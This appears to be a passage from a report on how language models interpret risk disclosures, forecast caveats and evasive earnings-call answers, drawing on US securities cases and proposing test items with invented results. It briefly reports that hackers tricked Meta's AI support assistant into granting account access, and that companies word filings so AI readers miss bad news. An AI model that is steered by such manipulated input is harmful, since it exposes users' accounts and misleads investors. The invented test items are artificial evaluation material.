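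The results need some caution because the method probably flagged some formulaic sentences written by people as AI-generated. An increase of 38% means that it had already flagged some sentences before ChatGPT's launch, when few companies can have been drafting filings with AI. Misclassifying formulaic sentences would create part of the measured link between AI use and standardised text. Companies with little to report may also be more willing to let a model draft their filings, and those filings would produce weak reactions whoever wrote them.

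AI drafting could also make boilerplate harder to count. A model can word the same generic warning differently for each company, so a measure based on shared eight-word sequences would miss it.

### Two ways to misread a generic warning

A model that takes every generic warning at face value will overstate risk. Suppose a section contains 50 such warnings, and the model gives each harm a 10% chance of happening in the coming year. If the harms were independent, the chance of at least one would be 99.5%. Almost every company would look dangerous, including those that list many risks only because their lawyers are thorough. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 gave both Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo the maximum risk rating in Chen and Guo's experiment, although both banks also disclosed serious specific risks.

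Generic warnings can also strongly influence the score when a method rates a whole filing by counting words. In *How Much of a 10-K Matters?*, the risk factor section made up 10 to 15% of the length of 94 companies' filings, but about 57% of the words left after filtering.

A model that ignores all generic warnings may miss a new problem, because companies often report one by editing an old paragraph. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that investors use AI to find changes in filings from one year to the next, while some companies word their filings so that models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information.

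A careful reader does not treat a generic warning as evidence that a company is riskier or safer than similar companies. After reading "We may experience cyberattacks," the reader should still assume the risk is normal for the industry. If the warning says "further cyberattacks," the reader should raise that estimate, because "further" implies that attacks have already happened.

### Test items for added paragraphs and changed clauses

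Two test items can detect these errors. In the added-paragraph item, the tester asks a model to rate the risk in a company's risk factor section from 0 to 10, inserts a generic paragraph, and asks again. The rating should hardly change. In the changed-clause item, the tester alters one clause of last year's text so that it describes more or less risk, and the rating should rise or fall accordingly.

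A tester can easily find generic risk paragraphs in other companies' filings because, as Marwaha notes, the SEC has required companies since 2020 to put general risk factors in a separate subsection. The borrowed paragraph must be true of the company in the test and must not reveal anything new about it. For instance, a warning about exchange rates would suggest that a purely domestic business had started selling abroad.

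The invented results below are for a battery maker whose original rating was 5. The figures are changes in the rating.

| Change to the text | Expert panel | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic paragraph added | +0.1 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Neutral paragraph of the same length added | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| "We have three suppliers" becomes "We have one supplier" | +1.5 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| "Deliveries could stop" becomes "Deliveries might stop" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

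Model A takes generic warnings at face value, while Model B discounts everything. The test needs both the added-paragraph item and the changed-clause item, because Model B would look almost perfect on the first alone and Model A on the second alone. The neutral paragraph, such as a description of the company's offices, shows that Model A is reacting to the warning and not to the extra length. Replacing "could" with "might" checks whether a model treats every edit as new information. The tester should also reverse the supplier change, going from one supplier to three, to see whether the rating falls.

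A rise of 1.2 is too large when the task is to interpret the text and the added paragraph would fit any company. Risky companies do disclose more risks, so raising the rating when the section grows would be reasonable in a forecast. A company's decision to add a paragraph can also be weak evidence of concern, which is why the panel's answer is +0.1 rather than zero.

The original rating should be near the middle of the scale, because a section that already scores 10 cannot score higher. The tester also needs to repeat each rating to separate real effects from random variation. Chen and Guo ran their calculation 30 times and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval.

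Their experiment is similar to the added-paragraph item. General risk factors contributed very little to Silicon Valley Bank's rating, which suggests that GPT-5.2 did not take generic warnings entirely at face value. However, that contribution is an average over many shortened versions of the filing, whereas the added-paragraph item adds a paragraph to the complete section. At a rating of 10, the extra paragraph could not have raised the score.

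Chen and Guo also describe a version that compares a filing with the previous year's text instead of an empty page. They argue that if a company rewrites the text under a heading to describe a more severe risk, that heading's contribution should rise. The changed-clause item is based on the same principle. But there can be several pages of text under one heading, so a method that measures contributions by heading can't show whether the model noticed a single clause.

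*Fin-RATE* (2026), a set of questions about SEC filings, includes some that require models to identify which risk factors a company added, removed or modified between two named years. These questions are useful practice for an analyst's task, but they prompt the model to look for changes. A model could answer them well and still overlook the same changes when rating or summarising a single filing.

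A tester can also use real edits instead of invented ones. Allmendinger and colleagues studied how companies revised their filings after AI incidents. They sorted the revisions into those that mention the incident, those that add information about that type of risk, and those that do neither. Edits that add nothing about a risk should leave the rating unchanged. Experts can judge how much the others should change it.

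The risk factor sections of large US companies average about 13.5 pages, according to an analysis that Chen and Guo cite. If a model misses a changed clause in the full section, the tester can repeat the item with only the paragraph that contains the clause. If the model then responds to "one supplier", it understands the clause but overlooks it among the other warnings. If it fails again, it has probably not recognised that depending on one supplier is riskier.

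## Forecasts, their caveats and evasive answers

A generic warning is least useful when it accompanies a forecast. If a company predicts 10% growth and adds only that "actual results may differ", investors can't judge what might make the forecast wrong. Under US law, a warning can protect the company from investors' lawsuits if the forecast fails, but usually only if the warning is specific.

### The safe harbour for forecasts

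For decades the SEC generally kept projections out of filings because it feared that unsophisticated investors would rely on them too heavily. *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (Brinker, 2012) reports that the agency changed course after finding that most investment decisions rested on estimates of future earnings. In 1979 the SEC adopted rules protecting forecasts that companies made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The rules rarely helped companies, because a court had to investigate a company's good faith before it could dismiss a case.

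Congress went further in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The act contains a safe harbour, a provision that shields companies from liability when investors sue over a forward-looking statement. The U.S. Code gives three routes to protection, joined by "or":

1. The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make results differ materially.
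2. The statement was immaterial.
3. The investors fail to prove that the executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

The safe harbour covers forecasts in the management discussion but not those in the financial statements or in an initial public offering. It applies only to private lawsuits, and it creates no duty to update an outdated forecast. The assumptions behind a forecast also count as forward-looking statements.

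The first route is easier for speakers on earnings calls. They can say that a statement is a forecast, that results might differ materially, and that a particular document, which must be readily available, explains why. A call transcript may therefore omit the specific caution that legally accompanies the forecast, so a tester who uses transcripts has to give the model that document as well.

The act does not define "meaningful". According to the National Law Review, courts have required warnings to be "company specific" and have rejected blanket disclaimers that an investment has risks. Boilerplate fails because a sentence that fits every company does not identify an important factor for the company using it. The company has to prove that its warning qualifies.

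A company doesn't have to predict exactly what will go wrong, though courts have disagreed about how closely its warning must match what happens. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court in *Asher v. Baxter* let investors seek internal evidence about whether a caution was adequate, unless the caution had named the risk that materialised. Some commentators feared this would make companies stop publishing forecasts, but the safe harbour remained in place.

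### Slayton v. American Express

American Express lost $123 million in 2000 on high-yield debt (bonds from riskier borrowers, and related securities). It lost another $182 million in the first quarter of 2001, but told investors it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower".

According to the lawyer Cydney Posner, the chief executive learned in early May that further losses were coming. Defaults had risen sharply on the bonds underlying some of the company's supposedly safer investments, and nobody yet knew how much this would cost. On May 15 the company filed its 10-Q with the forecast unchanged. In July it announced a write-down of $826 million, more than four times the first-quarter loss.

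The 10-Q cautioned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" might lead to more losses and make results differ from the forecast. In 2010 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this too vague to be meaningful because it amounted to telling investors that "if our portfolio deteriorates, then there will be losses in our portfolio." The same wording had appeared in several filings before and after May 2001, according to Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA Safe Harbor* (2010). The court reasoned that the company had not tailored the caution to the forecast, because the wording stayed the same while the problems changed.

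American Express still won by the third route, because the investors could not show that its executives knew the forecast was false. The evidence suggested that the company was trying in good faith to determine the size of its losses. The SEC had also argued that warning of "potential" deterioration was misleading because deterioration had already begun, but the court did not think the facts showed this.

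The company left the rising defaults out of the 10-Q, so no reader could have learned about them there. A model's summary that "American Express expects lower losses but warns that the high-yield market could deteriorate" would have been faithful to the filing, even though the forecast failed badly. Comparing each filing with the previous one also has a limit here, because an unchanged caution would have looked like evidence that nothing had happened.

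### Forecasts that the speaker knows are false

The court left Congress to decide whether a company can be protected if its caution omits a major risk it knew about. According to the act's legislative history, cautions had to cover realistic risks, but courts were not supposed to examine what the company was thinking. The judges saw no obvious way to decide which risks were realistic without asking what the company knew.

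Horwich (2010), in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, argues that the company is protected. The word "or" makes the routes to protection independent, and knowledge matters only to the third, so it cannot defeat the first. The history supports this reading, because the 1979 rules had failed by requiring courts to investigate good faith. Congress also drew on an older judicial doctrine, "bespeaks caution", under which sufficient warnings can make a forecast immaterial whatever the speaker believed. Horwich accepts that policy reasons may favor a different rule but finds no such rule in the statute.

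The Ninth Circuit took the same view in a 2010 case about Cutera, a maker of medical lasers that missed its revenue forecast after problems with its sales staff. Cutera had disclosed that its junior salespeople were underperforming and had warned that its results depended on them. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Broadens "Safe Harbor" Protection in Shareholder Suits*, the court held that these warnings were sufficient, which made the executives' state of mind irrelevant.

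Brinker accepts that the routes are alternatives but argues that a caution is not "meaningful" if it hides that the company knows the forecast is false. A forecast implies that the speaker believes it, has a reasonable basis for it, and knows of no undisclosed facts that seriously undermine it. If the company knows otherwise, that knowledge is itself an important factor, and a caution that omits it leaves out what investors most need to know.

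Horwich's reading fits the structure of the act better. If knowledge always defeated the first route, that route would protect only companies that the third already protects. Brinker would give the first route a smaller role, in which a caution that discloses what the company knew helps to rebut an accusation of fraud. But Brinker's reading is closer to what an investor would mean by a meaningful warning.

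Brinker describes Horwich's side as the majority view. Where courts follow it, a well-drafted caution does not guarantee that the company believes its forecast, so a detailed warning alone should not raise a model's confidence in the forecast.

### The parts of a forecast

Consider an invented forecast:

"If our new plant opens by June, we expect product revenue to grow by at least 10% next year. This assumes that our prices hold. The plant's operating permit is still pending, and a delay would reduce product revenue but not service revenue."

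| Part | Wording | What happens if a reader drops it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "we expect product revenue to grow by at least 10%" | Only the possible delay remains | Overstatement |
| Condition | "If our new plant opens by June" | The company seems to expect the growth even if the plant opens late | Understatement |
| Assumption | "This assumes that our prices hold" | The forecast seems safe from a price war | Understatement |
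| Caution | "permit is still pending, and a delay would reduce product revenue" | The reader does not learn of a known obstacle | Understatement |
| Scope of the caution | "but not service revenue" | The reader doubts the service business too | Overstatement |

Conditions and assumptions are easy to confuse. If the plant opens in September, the forecast's condition isn't met, so the company has made no forecast for that case. If prices fall, one of the forecast's assumptions is wrong, but the forecast still applies, with part of its basis gone.

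Dropping the condition can cause a large error. Suppose expert readers put the chance that the plant opens by June at 70%. They think the company has an 80% chance of reaching 10% growth if the plant opens by then and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of reaching 10% growth is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. A model that drops the condition and answers 80% has a signed risk error of −0.21, which is negative because growth is a favourable claim.

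The caution in this example applies to one forecast. Most filings also contain a general legend, a standard passage that covers every forecast in the document. It typically lists words that mark forward-looking statements, such as "expect" and "should", and states that results may differ because of competition, regulation or the economy. The legend can satisfy the requirement to identify a forecast. The Second Circuit accepted this in Slayton, where the company had explained which expressions it used for forecasts.

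A legend rarely shows which risk applies to which forecast. The American Express filing contained many other cautionary statements, but the company relied on only one in court, and the judges said they had "no way of knowing" whether the others identified important factors. A model has the same difficulty, and it overstates the risk if it treats a legend as a new doubt about one forecast. Dismissing the pending permit as part of the legend understates the risk.

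If the SEC adopted the protection Atkins suggested for companies that omit widely publicised risks, a company's silence about such a risk would be even weaker evidence that the risk did not affect it.

### Detecting forecasts and linking them to cautions

Researchers have made more progress on finding forecasts than on finding the caveats attached to them. *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (2023) describes a common task that uses 3,500 hand-labelled sentences from management discussions.

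In November 2026, *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang) tested two low-cost "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The models sorted 1,000 sentences from 10-Ks into specific forecasts, non-specific forecasts and sentences that were not forward-looking. They received instructions but no labelled examples. The paper compared them with a version of FinBERT trained for this task.

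| Model | Accuracy | Share of non-specific forecasts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| FinBERT, trained for the task | 92% | 91% |
| Jev | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 53% |

The trained model may have gained part of its advantage by learning the labellers' conventions, such as where they drew the line between specific and non-specific forecasts. The decision models did worst on non-specific forecasts. Mistaking these for specific forecasts would do little harm. Mistaking a forecast for a statement about the present would be worse, because the system would then not check for the cautionary language that goes with it.

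This task uses single sentences, so it can't show whether a model connects a forecast with the caution that qualifies it. "We expect growth of 10%" gets the same label whether the next sentence supports it or undermines it. To make that connection, a model must compare two passages, and success on single sentences may not carry over. The decision models beat the other methods on only two of four tasks that involved judging whether two headlines or questions matched.

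The nearest existing task comes from sustainability reporting. In *ESGPT* (2026), a model reads a climate claim and a piece of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or leaves it in dispute. These labels don't suit cautions, because a caution limits what the company has committed to and isn't evidence about whether a claim is true. For example, "The permit is still pending" neither supports nor refutes "we expect revenue to grow". A tester could keep the paired format but label whether the caution applies to the paired forecast, a different one, or every forecast in the document.

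Results from filings may not hold for earnings calls. In *Effective Performance Measurement* (2026), models trained to extract performance figures from SEC filings failed to generalise to calls. The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, found 45.5% of the figures that experts had marked in the calls. Another model judged the matches.

### Evasive answers in earnings calls

On a call, an analyst can ask directly about a missing condition or caution, and the executive can avoid the question. Evasion differs from hedging because a hedged answer can still be direct.

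Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, built a large test of whether models can recognise evasion. They started with 22.7 million question-and-answer pairs from earnings calls between 2002 and 2022 and used a three-level scale:

- A direct answer fully addresses the core of the question, for example with a figure or a clear yes or no.
- An intermediate answer gives related information but sidesteps the specific request.
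- A fully evasive answer ignores the question, refuses it or goes off topic.

They had first tried five levels, but annotators' agreement was poor, with a kappa below 0.5.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash independently labelled the answers in the 84,000 training items, and Ma and colleagues kept each label on which the two agreed. When they disagreed, those two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. A person labelled the 1,000 test items, and a second person labelled 100 of them as a check.

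The two people agreed on 89 of the 100. The three levels were equally common, so chance agreement was about one third, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.835. This is strong agreement, but only between two people on a small sample, and it does not measure how often the models' training labels were right. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate level.

Ma and colleagues used the training items to tune Eva-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters:

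| Model | Macro-F1 | F1 on intermediate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | 84.9% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| The small model before tuning | 34.3% | 33.3% |

Eva-4B's lead over the two models that labelled its training data is negligible with 1,000 test items. The result does show that a small model can learn to judge evasion about as well as its much larger teacher models.

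The test items are evenly balanced across answer types, whereas real calls contain far fewer evasive answers. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that about 11% of analysts' questions receive non-answers. If a detector caught 92% of evasive answers on a balanced test and 92% of its flags were correct, the same error rates on real calls would make only about 74% of its flags correct.

### What model consensus can show

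Two models that agree on a label may both be wrong. Hedges are a likely source of shared error because the definition of the intermediate level lists "I think" and "it's possible" as signs of evasion. Eva-4B made 152 errors on the test, and in about half of them it labelled a direct answer as intermediate, typically because of hedged wording. In one case, an analyst asked whether something was still expected to occur, and an executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." Eva-4B labelled this reply intermediate, although a person had labelled it direct.

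About a third of Eva-4B's errors were on items that five or six of the top models also got wrong. Ma and colleagues think these answers are ambiguous, which is plausible. But the models could also be misinterpreting hedging in the same way, and a consensus among them would then preserve the mistake.

Voting reduces the effect of individual models' quirks. On the disputed items, Claude Opus 4.5 favoured "direct", GPT-5.2 favoured "intermediate", and Gemini chose "fully evasive" more often than the others. Training on the majority label raised macro-F1 by 4.3 points over training on Claude's labels alone. To find errors that the models share, people would have to label a random sample of the items on which the models agreed and score hedged and unhedged answers separately.

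Later events are a poor substitute for human labels. In *Lie to me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) used a model to run 45 yes-or-no checks on the answers in 1,039 earnings calls, looking for hedging, refusal and other features. They tested whether the results predicted that the company would give notice of a late filing within two years. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen call followed by such a notice scores higher than a randomly chosen one that was not.

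The text checks scored 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Call length scored 0.71, and a model using the audio scored 0.90 in the main run and averaged 0.85 over three runs. Chen and Zhang conclude that the audio reveals evasiveness that the words do not. The audio clearly contains predictive information, but nobody labelled how evasive the speakers sounded, so the model may have detected stress or some other feature of the call. An executive can also answer every question directly and still file late, so the low text score doesn't show that the checks misread the answers.

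When testing how a model reads risk, a tester should ask whether the executive answered the question and, if so, what likelihood the answer conveys. A model that dismisses "margins will probably fall" as evasive misses an adverse forecast and understates the risk. If the executive refuses to answer, the model should report that the company gave no likelihood. Investors may reasonably suspect bad news, but they should include that suspicion in their own forecasts rather than attribute it to the company.

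### A test item with three caveats

A tester can measure how well a model handles cautions by attaching different ones to the same forecast. The invented forecast is "We expect product revenue to grow by at least 10% next year." Three versions are essential:

- In the version with no caveat, the forecast stands alone.
- The generic version adds "Actual results could differ materially from our expectations."
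- The specific version adds "Our largest product customer has not renewed its contract, which ends in March."

For each version, the tester asks the model how likely the growth is, based only on the passage. A faithful reader should be about as confident with the generic caveat as with no caveat, because the generic one is true of any forecast. It should be less confident with the specific caveat, which discloses a new obstacle.

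A fourth version tests scope by changing "product customer" to "service customer", which should leave confidence in product revenue unchanged. The answers below are invented.

| Caveat | Expert panel | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Generic | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Specific to product revenue | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Specific to service revenue | 70% | 50% | 70% |

Model A treats every caution as bad news. Its signed risk error is +0.15 on the generic version and +0.20 on the service version. Model B ignores cautions, so its error is −0.20 on the specific product version and zero on the other versions. A test without the specific product version would give Model B a perfect score.

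A specific caveat can raise confidence in a forecast when the danger it names is already well known, because a company that has identified its main danger has probably thought carefully about its forecast. The specific caveat in the test should therefore reveal an adverse fact that the reader could not have assumed.

The passage doesn't support an exact probability, so the changes between versions matter more than the starting figure of 70%. A model that answers 80%, 80%, 60% and 80% has interpreted the cautions as well as the panel. The tester should present each version in a separate session so that the model cannot compare them.

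Slayton suggests another pair of passages that contain the same forecast and the same generic caution. One also reports that orders were stable last month, and the other that they fell sharply. Confidence in the forecast should be lower for the second passage.

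## Risks described as possible that have already happened

In the American Express case, the SEC objected to a warning of "potential" deterioration because it believed the deterioration had already begun. Many risk factors raise the same problem. For example, a company might write "A data breach could harm our reputation" whether or not it has already had a breach.

### The literal meaning of "could" and the inference

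Taken literally, the sentence means that a breach could damage the company's reputation. It leaves open whether this has already happened. The company could add "and one did last March" without contradicting itself, which it couldn't do after "We have never had a data breach."

Many readers will still infer that no breach has happened, because they expect a company that knew of one to mention it. Linguists call this inference an implicature. It depends on what a cooperative speaker would normally mention, and the speaker can cancel it by adding more information.

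Lawyers argued over this inference in a shareholder lawsuit that Amalgamated Bank led against Facebook. Amalgamated Bank's *Brief for Respondents* gives the example of a business owner who warns an investor that a factory could burn down when it had burned down the week before. In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, someone says "I could lose my job if I'm ever arrested" a week after being arrested. Both warnings mislead, though neither makes a false statement about the past.

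The Department of Justice also gives an example in which the inference fails. Announcing that rain would cancel next month's outdoor concert does not suggest that yesterday was dry, because rain yesterday would not affect whether the concert goes ahead.

Describing an event as possible more strongly suggests that it hasn't happened when the event is unusual and a past occurrence would change the reader's view of the future. For example, "Our only factory could burn down" strongly suggests that the factory is still standing. Most large companies face cyberattacks regularly, so "We may experience cyberattacks" hardly suggests that a large company has never had one.

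When a company doesn't mention a past breach, a reader can reasonably infer that it probably hasn't had one, but some doubt remains. Suppose 20% of the companies in an industry have had a serious breach, and 60% of those mention it in their filings. The other 40% of breached companies, and all the companies without a breach, write only that a breach "could" happen. Of the companies that write only "could", 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%, have had a breach, so a reader should lower the estimate from 20% to about 9%.

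### Alphabet and the Google+ bug

Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, depended on this inference. *Triggers and Risks* (Terrell, 2025) traces both cases from the original filings to the Supreme Court.

In February 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in its 10-K that privacy concerns "could damage our reputation". In March and April, Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+. Since 2015 the bug had let outside developers collect profile data, such as email addresses and birth dates, that users had marked as private.

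Judge Ikuta (2021), in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, wrote that a Google bug had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of users, by the company's estimate. The company's legal and policy staff warned that disclosing it would bring immediate scrutiny from regulators, and the company chose to conceal it. Its next two 10-Qs stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October, and Alphabet's shares fell.

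A district court dismissed the investors' lawsuit because it saw no reason why a company should have to use a section about future risks to disclose a technical problem it had already fixed. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2021, holding that a warning about what "could" or "may" occur can mislead a reasonable investor when the company knows the risk has materialised. Fixing the bug had not removed the danger, because users and regulators could still react badly when they learned of it. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in March 2022.

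Alphabet published its February warning before Google found the bug. By the court's reasoning, the warning became misleading when the company reaffirmed it in April. As with American Express's unchanged warning, comparing the two filings would not have revealed the problem.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In December 2015 the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had built a database from Facebook users' data. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz taken by about 270,000 people, and had also obtained data on tens of millions of their friends. Facebook said publicly that it was "carefully investigating". According to the Department of Justice, Facebook soon concluded that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data in violation of Facebook's policies and told the firm to delete it, but did not publish these findings.

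In its February 2017 10-K, Facebook warned that a failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data", which in turn "could harm our business and reputation". In March 2018 newspapers reported the scale of the misuse, and Facebook's share price fell nearly 18% within a week. The following year Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that its "hypothetical phrasing" had created a false impression.

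The courts disagreed about which event Facebook had warned of. The district court read most of the warnings as about harm to the business, which had not yet happened in February 2017. It relied on *Williams v. Globus Medical*, in which a company warned that its sales could suffer if independent distributors left. One distributor had already left, but the appeals court in that case found the warning acceptable because the investors had not shown that sales were suffering at the time. The district court also thought the Guardian had already made the misuse of Facebook's data public.

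The Ninth Circuit reversed most of this in 2023. It held that improper access was itself one of the risks in the warning, and that Facebook had presented it as "purely hypothetical" after it had occurred. The warning could therefore be misleading even if nobody yet knew how much damage would follow. The court also found that the Guardian article had not settled the matter, because Facebook had said only that it was investigating.

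Facebook had disclosed past hacking and phishing attacks in the same section, but the majority considered this irrelevant because the academic had not hacked anything. A model needs to make the same distinction and not treat an admission that one kind of incident has happened as an admission that another has.

Judge Bumatay dissented on the risk factors, arguing that Facebook had never represented that it was free of serious breaches. According to Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the majority still upheld the dismissal of claims about other warnings, including one that people might not find Facebook's products "useful, reliable, and trustworthy". In both cases, the Ninth Circuit decided only that the investors' complaints were strong enough to proceed, not that either company had committed fraud.

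### The arguments at the Supreme Court

Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court. In its brief, as quoted by Terrell, Facebook argued that risk factors are "forward-looking and probabilistic", so a reasonable investor would not read them as certifying that an event had never occurred. When the SEC wants companies to disclose past events, it asks for them in other parts of Regulation S-K. In Rev's *Facebook and Cambridge Analytica Hearing*, a transcript of the oral argument, Facebook's lawyer says that "if something occurs, harm may follow" does not require that the event has never occurred.

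Facebook also relied on *Macquarie*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2024 under which investors can sue under the main antifraud rule over half-truths but not over pure omissions. Facebook argued that if every "could" implied that the risk had never occurred, investors could turn any omission into a half-truth.

Amalgamated Bank replied that Item 105 requires a "plain English" discussion of what makes an investment risky, and that a recent disaster is one such factor. Risk factor sections often describe past events, so investors have no reason to assume that these sections concern only the future. The shareholders agreed with Facebook that a company need not disclose a past event too minor to matter to investors.

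The US government supported the shareholders but did not argue that "could" always implies that the event has never happened. The Department of Justice proposed asking whether a reasonable investor would take the warning to mean that the event had not happened, and whether the event would matter to that investor's view of the company. It compared warnings to the company's statement of opinion in Omnicare, which could imply facts about how the company had formed that opinion. It also noted that in 2018 the SEC had advised companies to mention past cybersecurity incidents where readers needed them for context.

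Facebook was right about the literal meaning of its warnings, but it went too far in concluding that they could never imply anything about the past. An investor who read that a company's only factory "could burn down" would feel misled to learn that it already had, whatever section the warning appeared in. According to Labaton's *The Supreme Court Dismisses Facebook's Writ of Certiorari*, Justice Sotomayor told Facebook's lawyer that the company was proposing an absolute rule of its own while accusing the Ninth Circuit of adopting one. Facebook's rule would also have protected warnings without imposing the conditions that Congress attached to the safe harbour for forecasts.

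The Supreme Court never chose between these positions. On November 22, 2024, sixteen days after the argument, it dismissed *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* as "improvidently granted" in a one-sentence order. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place (Mann, *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*). Coyne (2025), in *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank*, notes that it also left lower courts without guidance on how to judge misleading risk disclosures.

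Facebook's best precedent was *Bondali v. Yum! Brands*, a 2015 decision by the Sixth Circuit. Investors alleged that when the fast-food company warned that food safety problems could hurt its profits, it already knew that eight batches of its chicken in China had tested positive for drug residues. The court called risk disclosures "inherently prospective" and thought investors were unlikely to infer anything about current conditions from them. But the decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. The judges also allowed for exceptions and suggested that eight batches were too few to matter.

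Other courts have been more willing to accept the inference. In a 1996 case, investors alleged that Westinghouse warned that its loss reserves might prove inadequate if the economy weakened, even though it knew they were already inadequate. The Third Circuit allowed the claim to proceed.

Facebook argued that six circuits, including the Third, require a company to disclose a past event only if it is already harming the business or inevitably will harm it. Amalgamated Bank denied in its *Brief in Opposition* that the circuits disagreed. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues still wrote that other circuits apply the Ninth Circuit's standard more narrowly and that the Supreme Court has left the issue undecided.

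### The three statuses of a risk

A risk's status describes whether the harm has happened, and to whom, according to the text. Allmendinger and colleagues used three labels for status, shown here with invented examples.

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | The harm could occur | "Our chatbot could give customers wrong advice." |
| Elsewhere | The harm has occurred to others or in general | "Chatbots at other banks have given customers wrong advice." |
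| Materialised | The harm has occurred to the company or through its own AI | "Our chatbot has given customers wrong advice and may do so again." |

"Elsewhere" means at other organisations. The labels describe only a disclosure's wording, so Facebook's 2017 warning about data misuse would count as hypothetical even though the misuse had already happened.

Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels by following written instructions. It first separated passages that named a harm AI could cause or had caused from those that mentioned AI only as a business matter, such as competition. Only passages that named a harm received a status. To assign "elsewhere" or "materialised", the model had to copy the exact words stating that the harm had occurred, so those labels are easy to check.

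If more than one status applied, the model assigned the strongest, with "materialised" ranked highest. Under the instructions, "have and could" also applies to every verb that follows, so a passage that uses the phrase about AI subjecting the company to lawsuits counts as materialised. This makes labelling consistent, but it can overstate what has happened. A company that writes "AI errors have and could lead to complaints, lawsuits and fines" may have received only complaints. Rules like this also change how many past events a study counts.

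Under another rule, the AI harm counts as hypothetical if a company reports past cyberattacks but mentions AI only as something that may worsen future ones.

Two filings by Meta, formerly Facebook, contain a real minimal pair. In January 2026 the company wrote that its AI initiatives and other product launches "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities that are not fully mitigated". In its 10-Q of April 30, the company changed only "may introduce" to "have introduced" in that sentence. Between the two filings, hackers had begun tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts.

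With the new verb, Meta admits that the vulnerabilities exist, but not that anyone has exploited them. A model shown each sentence on its own and asked whether Meta's initiatives have introduced vulnerabilities should answer "not stated" for the old sentence and "yes" for the new one. If asked whether an attacker has exploited one, it should answer "not stated" for both.

### What the incident study shows about model reading

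Allmendinger and colleagues report only an overall kappa of 0.89, with no separate figure for status. Only about 32% of the risk factor passages disclosed an AI risk, so a random sample of 100 would include about 32 with a status to check. If a tenth of those described materialised risks, the sample would include only about three such passages. The model could mislabel all of them as hypothetical with little effect on the overall kappa.

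The study's main result measures gaps in what companies disclose and gives little indication of how well models interpret hedges. Of the 1,901 incidents, 950 belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. A filing counted as disclosing a risk whatever status label the risk received, so a model that confused every "could" with "has" would have produced the same result.

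The matched filings could still supply passages for a test. In 845 cases, the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the relevant passage unchanged in 378 of these cases, and in another 368 its changes added nothing about that risk.

These passages are not necessarily misleading, because the incident may have been too small to matter to investors or the company may already have admitted similar events. Tesla, for example, wrote in 2021 that its vehicles "have been involved" in accidents resulting in death or injury and that it expected more. A tester would therefore have to label each passage's status by hand before using it.

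### Three versions of one warning

A tester can measure how a model interprets whether a risk has already happened by giving it three versions of an invented company's filing and asking about each, "According to the filing, has the company had a breach of its customer database?" The model answers "yes", "no" or "not stated", and quotes the words that support a "yes" or "no".

| Version | Text | Right answer | Wrong answer | Error |
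|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could" | "We could experience a breach of our customer database, which could harm our reputation." | Not stated | No | Understatement |
| | | | Yes | Overstatement |
| "Have and could" | "We have experienced and could again experience a breach of our customer database, which could harm our reputation." | Yes | Not stated or no | Understatement |
| "Could", with the event reported elsewhere in the filing | The first version's warning, plus a note to the accounts: "In January an intruder copied 40,000 records from our customer database." | Yes | Not stated or no | Understatement |

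Answering "no" to the first version treats the company's silence as a denial. The Ninth Circuit held that a reasonable investor would have taken Facebook's warning as "merely conjectural", but this does not support answering "no", because the court was describing a false impression that the warning could create. A model that reports that impression as fact misleads its user. In February 2017, a faithful answer would have been that Facebook described improper access as a possibility and did not state whether it had happened. A tester can ask separately what probability a reader would assign to a past breach.

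A model that answers "yes" attributes to the company an admission it did not make. The model might treat any risk a company warns about as one that has already occurred. It might also draw on training data about the event, as a current model could with Cambridge Analytica. Using an invented company removes this second source of error.

A model that always answers "yes" would get two of the three versions right. The tester should therefore add a passage in which the company denies having had a breach, where the right answer is "no", and another in which the only breaches mentioned are at competitors, where the right answer is "not stated".

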